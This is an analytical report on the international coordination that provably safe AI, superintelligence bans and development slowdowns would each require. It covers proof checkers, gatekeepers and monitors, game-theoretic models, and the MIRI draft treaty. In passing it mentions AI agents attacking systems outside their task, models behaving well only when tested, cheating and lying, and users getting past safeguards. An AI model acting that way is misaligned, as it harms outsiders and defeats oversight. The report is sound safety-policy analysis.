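# Coordination requirements of provably safe AI compared with bans and slowdowns on AI development

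## What provable safety, bans and slowdowns ask of the world

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when a machine-checkable mathematical proof shows that it meets a stated safety rule. Supporters see it as a way to keep building powerful AI without losing control of it. Others worried about the same danger would prohibit the most capable AI or slow its development. Even a technically sound plan can fail if it needs more agreement among companies and states than it can get.

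Agreement matters because a firm that loses control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, may endanger everyone, including competitors who took every precaution. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a public cost because it threatens "the developer and rival alike". A mild version has already occurred. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the targets were outsiders. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who favour proofs, concede in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that solving the technical problem is not enough unless the whole world adopts the solution.

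### One rule for each approach

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a rule for provably safe AI that is short enough to write into a treaty. GPUs, the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models, would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the chip's specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' version, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof certificate that the AI meets the specification, given the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

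A ban prohibits AI development above some limit on capability or computation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid new training that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, and require monitoring of new training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A ban need not be permanent. Roussel and colleagues recount that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It would lift only once most scientists agree that developers will keep superintelligence safe and under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

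A slowdown lowers the pace of AI progress without determining what is eventually built. The simplest form would be an agreed interval between generations of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. After training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

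These approaches overlap. A very long interval works much like a temporary ban, and a ban that ends only when somebody proves superintelligence safe is similar to the chip rule.

### What a proof can show, and what a test can show

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property on every possible input, using rules that a machine can apply.

A program might store one number, which starts at 0. At each step, it responds to an outside signal by adding 4 or subtracting 6. A valve that must stay shut will open if the number ever equals 7. We need to prove that this never happens, whatever signals arrive.

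A tester could feed in signals and watch. But fifty steps allow 2^50 different sequences, more than a thousand trillion, and nothing stops the program after fifty steps. The obvious proof fails as well. One would like to show that if the number is not 7 now, it will not be 7 after the next step, and that is false: 3 is not 7, but 3 + 4 is. The way through is to notice that the number is always even. After that the proof takes three lines:

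- The number starts at 0, which is even.
- Adding 4 to an even number, or subtracting 6 from one, gives an even number.
- 7 is odd, so the number never equals 7.

A person or a program might try a great many useless ideas before thinking of evenness, but checking the three lines takes no ingenuity. Serious proofs are also harder to find than to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding a proof means searching an enormous space. Yet Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in fully formal steps, has a checker of only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. No AI, however clever, can get a false theorem past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI that nobody trusts write both the program and its proof, but never the checker.

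The proof about the valve covers the program but not the hardware it runs on. If a memory fault flips one bit and turns a stored 6 into a 7, the valve opens even though the theorem is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. A good world model would include such faults but could still be wrong about something else. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 per cent. The specification can fail too, for example if the valve also opens at 8 and nobody wrote that down.

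Testing examines the real system, so it can expose faults that no modeller thought of. One bad result is enough to refute a claim of safety, but a long run of good results is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is a little optimistic, since the usual 95 per cent upper bound after zero failures is about three in a million. Either figure holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to such cars. An AI system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests.

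### Five measures of coordination burden

The coordination burden of a rule depends on who must take part, what they give up, what somebody must check, how the parties stop breaches, and how long the arrangement must last.

The necessary participants can differ even within one proposal. In one step of Amodei's plan for pacing, his word for a slowdown, Anthropic acts alone by giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Another step requires the frontier companies in democratic countries to take part, and a third requires those countries' governments to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The chip rule requires the participation of companies that make powerful hardware, some of which build no AI models.

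Parties to an agreement give up what they would have had without it: revenue, a military lead, earlier cures, or the privacy of their laboratories. The same rule can require the leader to give up its lead and a laggard its chance of catching up.

Rival states that do not trust one another need verification to give them what *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls "justified confidence in compliance". Inspectors will usually be checking a proxy for what the parties fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk. A safety specification and the length of a delay are also proxies.

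Enforcement deals with defection, which means either breaking an agreement or staying outside it to gain an advantage over those who keep it. The draft treaty relies on familiar forms of pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware on which a breach is physically impossible, but someone must still make sure that everyone uses it.

The five measures range in duration from Anthropic's 14 days per model, through a ban that lasts until scientists agree, to a chip rule with no natural end date. A rule that binds four companies forever and one that binds every state for two years both demand a lot, but there is no common unit for comparing them.

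### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Whether rivals accept a burden depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes, and game theory represents these rankings as payoffs. Suppose two states face a rule, and each must choose whether to restrain itself as the rule requires or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate three kinds of game. They show what one state receives, and its rival faces the same table.

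| Game | Both restrain | It races, rival restrains | Both race | It restrains, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In deadlock, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both prefer a shared race (3) to shared restraint (2). Better inspection would not help, because neither state wants the restraint a treaty would deliver. Only a change in the payoffs could help. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Any single round is a deadlock, but unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster.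 If the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent, both would do better by always choosing safety, even though the unsafe move still scores higher within each round.

The two states then face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint (3) to a mutual race (2), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race, and this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to American AI companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

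An agreement can resolve a prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs. Suppose a treaty fines every racer 2 points. Racing alone then yields 2 and racing together yields 0, so restraint is the better choice whether or not the other side races. If inspectors catch only some racers, the expected fine shrinks, and with these numbers the treaty deters racing only if they catch more than half.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone. In the table, mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing against a restrained rival only 3, so a state should restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, and race if it expects a race. There are two equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each believes about the other. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected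 payoff when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain itself. If restraining alone would be disastrous, worth −5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 87.5 per cent.

Going first also has different effects in a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes that rational players have no trouble cooperating in a stag hunt if they move in turn. If one state visibly restrains itself, its rival gets a payoff of 4 for joining in and 3 for racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 3 for joining in and 4 for taking advantage of that restraint.

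People disagree about which of these games describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race between states to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The ambiguity is older than AI. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms restraint between states as both games. Some of the disagreement may come from treating the game as fixed by who the rivals are, when it also depends on the proposed rule. The same two states could be in deadlock over a permanent ban and in a stag hunt over a 90-day wait, or the other way round.

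Assuming only two players also makes coordination look easier than it is. The encyclopedia's example of a stag hunt with many players is a lake that a single polluter can spoil. Suppose a state needs 87.5 per cent confidence that nobody else will race, and ten others could, each deciding independently. It must then think each of them about 98.7 per cent likely to hold back.

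## The case for provably safe AI as a basis for agreement

A state that has to be almost certain of its rivals' restraint cannot rely on promises. Supporters of provably safe AI think mathematics could supply part of that certainty, because a state can check a rival's proof without trusting the rival. How much agreement this takes depends on the version of the proposal. The strong version applies the chip rule to powerful hardware everywhere. The weaker version uses proofs to guard particular uses of AI, such as running a power grid, and lets people elsewhere build what they like. The two versions share much of their mathematics, and Tegmark and Omohundro, who set out the strong version in 2023, both helped write the framework behind the weaker one a year later.

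### Hardware that runs only proved code

The oldest part of the strong version is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it will meet a specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. The original applications were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of much larger properties, and they expect AI to find the proofs.

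The receiving machine is provably compliant hardware, which can operate only within a formal specification. Examples include the GPUs of the chip rule, a lock that opens only for the right key, and an aircraft that will not fly into a building. A provable contract governs each device by having secure hardware check a list of conditions before it allows an action. Provable contracts extend the idea of the smart contract, a blockchain program that completes a transaction once its conditions hold. Meta-contracts constrain how other contracts can be written or changed. They might set the voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law, and those at the highest level might encode basic human values.

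Most of the code on these machines would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would still do the learning. The path has three steps:

1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI rewrites them as proof-carrying code.
3. Industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof of compliance, to a specification as strict as the risk requires.

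A single laboratory could attempt the first two steps, but the third requires international cooperation. Tegmark and Omohundro explain it mainly by analogy with medicines. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to meet standards that society had agreed on. Unlike drug standards, these would be enforced by hardware, under a mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful chips. The analogy makes the third step look easier than it is, because the FDA can protect Americans from a bad drug without controlling what pharmacies sell in other countries, whereas an unproved superintelligence could harm people in any country, no matter where it was built.

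Their worked case is a bioterrorist attack. A group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, spreads the virus by drone and then uses AI to push its message on social media. In a world of provable contracts, the attack would meet a demand for proof at every stage:

- Biochemical design software would produce only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans.
- Data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, and chip factories would not sell chips without the proof checks.
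- DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and neither would drones.
- Social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

Stopping the virus at any one stage before its release is enough, so the scheme can survive some failures. But attackers can choose their suppliers, and they would look for a synthesis company without the checks and a drone without a contract, so nearly all the manufacturers at each stage must take part.

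Proving that a design is safe for humans would also require a good deal of biology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, Omohundro explains that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else. That is far easier to prove, but it leaves the board with the hard task of judging which sequences are safe. Every country with such machines would have to accept the board's list, and a new medicine would have to wait until its sequence was added.

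Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Because the strong version would control the chips, it would also give regulators a way to slow frontier AI, for instance through chips that stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens.

More ambitiously, they also hope that networks of contracts could eliminate prisoner's dilemmas by making each participant bear the costs it imposes on others. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, this would amount to a fine of 2 points that hardware collects automatically. The fine would work only on a state that had installed the contract, and a state that expects to win the race has little reason to install it.

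### Proofs for one use at a time

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof once an AI system passes some threshold of risk. But their framework can be applied to one system at a time, by assessing the quality of its world model, safety specification and verifier. They grade each of these on a scale from nothing at all to near perfection.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
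|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: no model, because the proof covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in every context |
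| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is the lowest level at which the verifier can run for a limited time and then report how much it has not covered. A high score on one scale does not make up for a low score on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is rigorous, but it applies only to a simulator that nobody understands. Two governments comparing certificates would therefore have to compare all three scores.

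In use, the AI proposes an action, and a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification. The AI can remain an inscrutable neural network, because the proof may concern only its outputs. While the system runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model's predictions. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. Operators can also issue a certificate for a fixed period, after which the AI must pass verification again or hand over control. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that use software tools, with a proof check before each requested operation. This method needs no model of the agent's reasoning, but it assumes that the model it does use covers every relevant change during the operation, including changes that outsiders make.

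The method suits some problems much better than others. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but calls it unpromising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the framework, objects in the comments that its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. His objection is fair whenever somebody uses the success of the weaker version as evidence for the strong one, since a proof about a grid controller is much better evidence that proofs about grid controllers are possible than that every powerful chip could run on proofs.

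### Three claims about coordination

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their framework would make agreement easier, chiefly because rivals can check a certificate with very little trust. A government that doubts a rival's AI could run a short checking program on its own computers, instead of having to either believe the rival's own tests or ask to test a system the rival would rather keep hidden. They compare this to nuclear treaties, and say that states could ratify some of them largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear work to military ends. The comparison is good evidence that rivals need verification, but weaker evidence that certificates would provide enough of it. Nuclear inspectors also worry about undeclared sites, and a certificate for one AI system is no evidence about another that its owner has kept secret.

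Ammann adds that parties could use zero-knowledge proofs to establish some properties without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. They put the balls behind their back, swap them or not, and bring them out again, and a friend says whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, but still does not know which is red.

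Ammann's examples of zero-knowledge proofs are a proof that nobody has flagged a DNA sequence as dangerous and a proof that a computing cluster stayed under an agreed number of FLOP during training. A rival that relied on evaluations instead would probably have to see commercially or strategically sensitive data. But the draft treaty on superintelligence would impose a limit on FLOP, so zero-knowledge proofs could help to police a ban as well. Ammann also writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 update on a British research programme, that adapting the technique to the scale of the problem needs further work.

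Another claimed benefit is public scrutiny. The developer has to write down every assumption behind the guarantee, so a regulator or an outside critic can reject any of them. Two governments that cannot agree on whether an AI is "safe" might make more progress by debating whether one blackout in a thousand years is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. But few citizens can read a specification in formal logic, and those who can will become increasingly important. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, report that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main constraint has become writing specifications and choosing models. Whoever writes the specifications also gains power over everyone who has to comply with them.

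The last benefit is that proofs can cost less than testing when developers build many systems. Thorough testing costs money for every new AI system, which tempts developers to cut corners. Much of the cost of proofs comes at the start, in writing the specification and building the tools, and later systems can reuse both. Suppose testing costs 10 units per system, while proofs cost 100 units once and 2 more per system. For ten systems, testing would cost 100 units and proofs 120, but for twenty, testing would cost 200 and proofs 140.

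Recent evidence suggests that proofs about software are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of formal proof for a single verification project. No person could read that much, but a trusted checker can verify the proofs without anyone reading them. ARIA (2025), the British research agency that funds Ammann's programme, cancelled plans to fund a team to train AI for this kind of work because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide most of the ability anyway.

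Cheap proofs make defection less tempting, but a gatekeeper also blocks useful actions that nobody has managed to prove safe, which gives an advantage to competitors without one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that, without cooperation, rivals rationally sacrifice verification to preserve their relative capability. The first developer to act also pays the 100 units, while the others can wait and copy. ARIA's programme reduces this second problem by making its tools open-source by default.

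### Two rivals and one power grid

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that states jointly evaluate the risks of infrastructure that crosses borders. Suppose two rival states, North and South, have connected electricity grids. North wants an AI to control its batteries. South fears that a mistake or a deliberate attack would black out both countries.

The grid should run at 50 hertz, and both states want to keep it within 0.5 hertz of that. Call the current deviation x. In a very simple world model, with invented numbers, two things change x each second. The controller can shift it by up to 0.2 hertz in either direction, and outside disturbances, such as a power station failing, can shift it by up to 0.1. The gatekeeper allows an action only if it would bring the deviation to 0.4 hertz or less before any disturbance arrives. The proof is then short:

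- The deviation starts at 0.5 hertz or less.
- From there, a permitted action always exists, since reaching 0.4 takes a shift of at most 0.1 and the controller can manage 0.2.
- After a permitted action, a disturbance of 0.1 can raise the deviation to 0.5 at most, so the same argument applies in the next second, and in every second after that.

South can check this without seeing North's AI, because the argument holds whatever the AI proposes. If the AI proposes nothing acceptable, the backup controller picks a permitted action. A real grid has far too many variables for a proof like this. For such cases, Ammann hopes to train neural networks to find compact certificates that take much less computation to check than to discover.

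Before South accepts the certificate, the two states must agree on several matters that no proof can settle. One is the size of the disturbances. If South believes they can reach 0.15 hertz, North can adopt the larger figure, tighten the gatekeeper's limit from 0.4 to 0.35 and prove the theorem again. This is a convenient way to resolve the disagreement, because a model that allows larger disturbances also covers smaller ones. But it works only if the controller can keep up. At 0.25 hertz, a run of disturbances in one direction would outpace the controller by 0.05 hertz every second and carry the grid out of its band within eleven seconds. No certificate could exist because the safety claim would be false, and North would have to buy more batteries.

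The states also have to agree on the specification. As it stands, North's controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a million South customers, and the proof would still hold. South would want a clause about disconnections. North might want one about South's power stations, which South might refuse to describe accurately for military reasons.

Then they need a checker that both trust, which is fairly easy when it has a few hundred lines of code. They also need evidence that North's machines are running the gatekeeper that the proof covers, and Ammann counts getting this evidence among the open problems. A cryptographic signature can tie a certificate to a particular piece of software, but South would still need confidence in the underlying hardware. The states must also decide who takes over when the monitor finds that the grid is not behaving as the model predicts.

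To make this agreement, North and South need a shared interest in avoiding blackouts and enough engineering in common to specify what counts as one. They don't need to like each other or agree about AI in general. The agreement would also leave North free to train a superintelligence that has not been proved safe.

### The argument that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to control superintelligence. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a sentence is true in every model of a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. It follows that a sentence without a proof must be false in at least one model. They then argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

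The logic is sound for a completely described finite machine, and it hardly depends on Gödel. The program from the previous section, which adds 4 or subtracts 6 and must never store a 7, has only about four billion possible values if it keeps its number in 32 bits of memory. A computer can follow every transition between those values. It will either find a route to 7 or finish the list without finding one, in which case the list is a proof that the program never stores a 7.

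Finiteness matters here. A program with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open the valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms. The completeness theorem then supplies a model in which the valve opens, but only after a number of steps larger than any ordinary whole number, so no attacker could reach that step.

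So the theorem establishes that an exact finite description of a machine has either a proof of safety or a flaw, but not that anyone can find either one. The number of possible states of one megabyte of memory has 2.4 million digits, and a proof that works through them all would never fit in the universe. A system can therefore be safe without anyone ever writing down the proof, or have a flaw that no attacker ever exploits. For example, anyone who guesses a 256-bit key can break into the system it protects, but engineers rely on guessing taking far too long. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this too, since their provable contracts check cryptographic signatures.

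The remaining argument is a prediction about attackers. Omohundro later said roughly that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI is likely to find whatever is wrong with it. This is plausible, and the work on 123 libraries supports it, because Anthropic found bugs during the proofs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the prediction depends on how common flaws are and how good attackers will become, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on either.

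The theorem also does not cover anything left out of the description, such as the flipped bit that opened the valve in the previous section. Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit.

Even if accepted in full, the argument compares AI with proofs only to AI without them. It leaves out a ban, under which there would be no superintelligence to find the flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro's reply is that ordinary politics cannot stop people from running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on whatever hardware they can get. But ordinary politics would also have to get the proof-checking chips into that hardware and the old chips out.

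### What each version requires

On the five measures of coordination burden, the versions come out very differently.

| Measure | Strong version: proofs on all powerful hardware | Weaker version: proofs for particular uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly every maker and owner of powerful chips, and their governments | One operator, plus any neighbours who share the risk |
| What they give up | All unproved code on powerful hardware | Actions that the gatekeeper cannot verify, and the cost of the first proofs |
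| What somebody must check | That chips everywhere contain a working proof checker | The certificate, its assumptions and the system that is running |
| How the parties stop breaches | Chips block unproved code; states must still stop anyone making or keeping other chips | The gatekeeper blocks actions; a regulator or contract keeps the gatekeeper in place |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely | As long as the use continues, with renewals |

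The strong version needs near-universal adoption because a non-adopting group with just a twentieth of the world's computing power could complete in twenty months a training run that would take the whole world's computing power one month. It may also be hard to define which hardware must be covered. Omohundro worries that small models on mobile phones could become capable enough to cause harm, and if so, "powerful hardware" would include billions of devices that people already own.

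What the parties give up depends heavily on when the rule takes effect. Today's frontier models are neural networks without safety proofs, so a rule that took effect now would in effect ban frontier AI until the proofs arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that provably safe AI was 3 to 15 years away. If states waited for the proofs before applying the rule, it would restrain nobody in the meantime. Tegmark and Omohundro think the expense could be worth it either way. They ask whether human survival would justify spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion, which is nearly half of the world's output in 2023.

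The weaker version can start with a single user. A University of Oxford project aims to give the operators of Great Britain's grid enough confidence to use AI agents that coordinate electricity supply and demand. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists extending the project's software to handle a gatekeeper among its aims. That work needs a grant and a willing grid operator, but not a treaty. Research on such methods also has support across borders. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose planning committee included scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing as well as Berkeley and MIT, lists AI with guaranteed safety among its research areas. However, agreeing that guaranteed safety deserves study is much easier than agreeing not to deploy AI without it.

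Some of the weaker version's supporters once expected it to grow into the strong one. ARIA's programme set out in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann judged that a timely international consensus had become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also proposes that democracies spread the practice by admitting AI products to their markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards, which would give companies that want those customers a reason to comply. This rule would not affect a government building superintelligence for its own armed forces, because it would not be selling a product, and nothing else in the weaker version would stop it.

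## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban want to forbid everyone, including governments, from building superintelligence for commercial or military use, because they doubt that any safety method will be ready in time. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft of such a ban. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, sees "no technical solution in sight".

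A modern AI's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set during training, rather than from rules that engineers write line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why it acts as it does. MIRI's researchers note that developers have failed at much easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users still get round safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. These failures are good grounds for doubting that companies will solve the harder problem on schedule, though they don't show that it is insoluble. MIRI's researchers also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

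States can ban a machine without knowing how to make it safe, so a prohibition does not depend on solving any of these problems. Miotti also argues that a solution would not be enough, since nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it.

Supporters can also argue that negotiators could easily state the limit. MIRI's researchers would prefer to restrict what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting the number of calculations used in training instead. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which would be dangerous to test. The draft would therefore treat anyone who exceeds the computing limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The United States and China would interpret a limit of 10^24 FLOP the same way, whereas North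 and South could disagree about the safety specification for a single power grid.

### The United States and China first

Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other states would join later. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

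They expect the two powers to get nearly all other countries to join by offering access to chips and security and by threatening sanctions. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its territory. Under the draft, Taiwan would accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a gradual path to this agreement. The two countries would start by promising not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. They would next warn each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits while testing inspection methods together. The early steps require little enough of either country to be plausible, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime.

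### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft has four main numerical limits. An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and the draft measures other chips by how many H100s they equal.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
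| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Connecting chips in a cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared facility open to monitoring |

Companies have already trained models above the highest of these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep running those models, many of which anyone can download, so the draft sets a tighter limit on training them further. A technical body under the council could authorise larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

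The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, somebody with a cluster just under the limit could complete an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP, the monitoring threshold, in a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is prohibited. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. States would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters in their territory and move them into declared facilities.

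The draft also restricts research, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The restrictions cover major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the banned categories. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

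Restricting research makes the ban much less simple. Officials would have to decide whether a new idea would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", which takes as much judgement as many safety specifications do. MIRI's researchers dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track, although millions of other people know the basics.

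### States that stay out

States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they might rent monitored chips in member states. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities. Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression, and the council would review whether it was justified.

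A member could withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Supporters often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence must prevent anyone from building it, not just from using it. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging here, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite a treaty with 191 parties. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this and say that a superintelligence ban cannot allow even one such failure.

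*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states would not defect from a ban if they understood the danger. It says a reckless government might accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone in return for a 95 per cent chance of great power, but none would knowingly choose suicide.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section can show the limits of this argument. In that game, a state received 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose that any race, by one state or both, also has a probability p of a disaster worth 0 to everybody. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − p). At a risk of 5 per cent that is 3.8, so racing is still better than restraint, but above 25 per cent it falls below 3 and restraint is better. If the rival is already racing, though, joining in yields 2(1 − p) and holding back yields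 1 − p, so joining in is better unless disaster is certain. If governments believe the risk is above 25 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt. They would want the treaty, but they would still need inspections before they trusted one another to keep it. The supplement also calls for monitoring, and for military force if a state presses ahead.

### Who supports a ban

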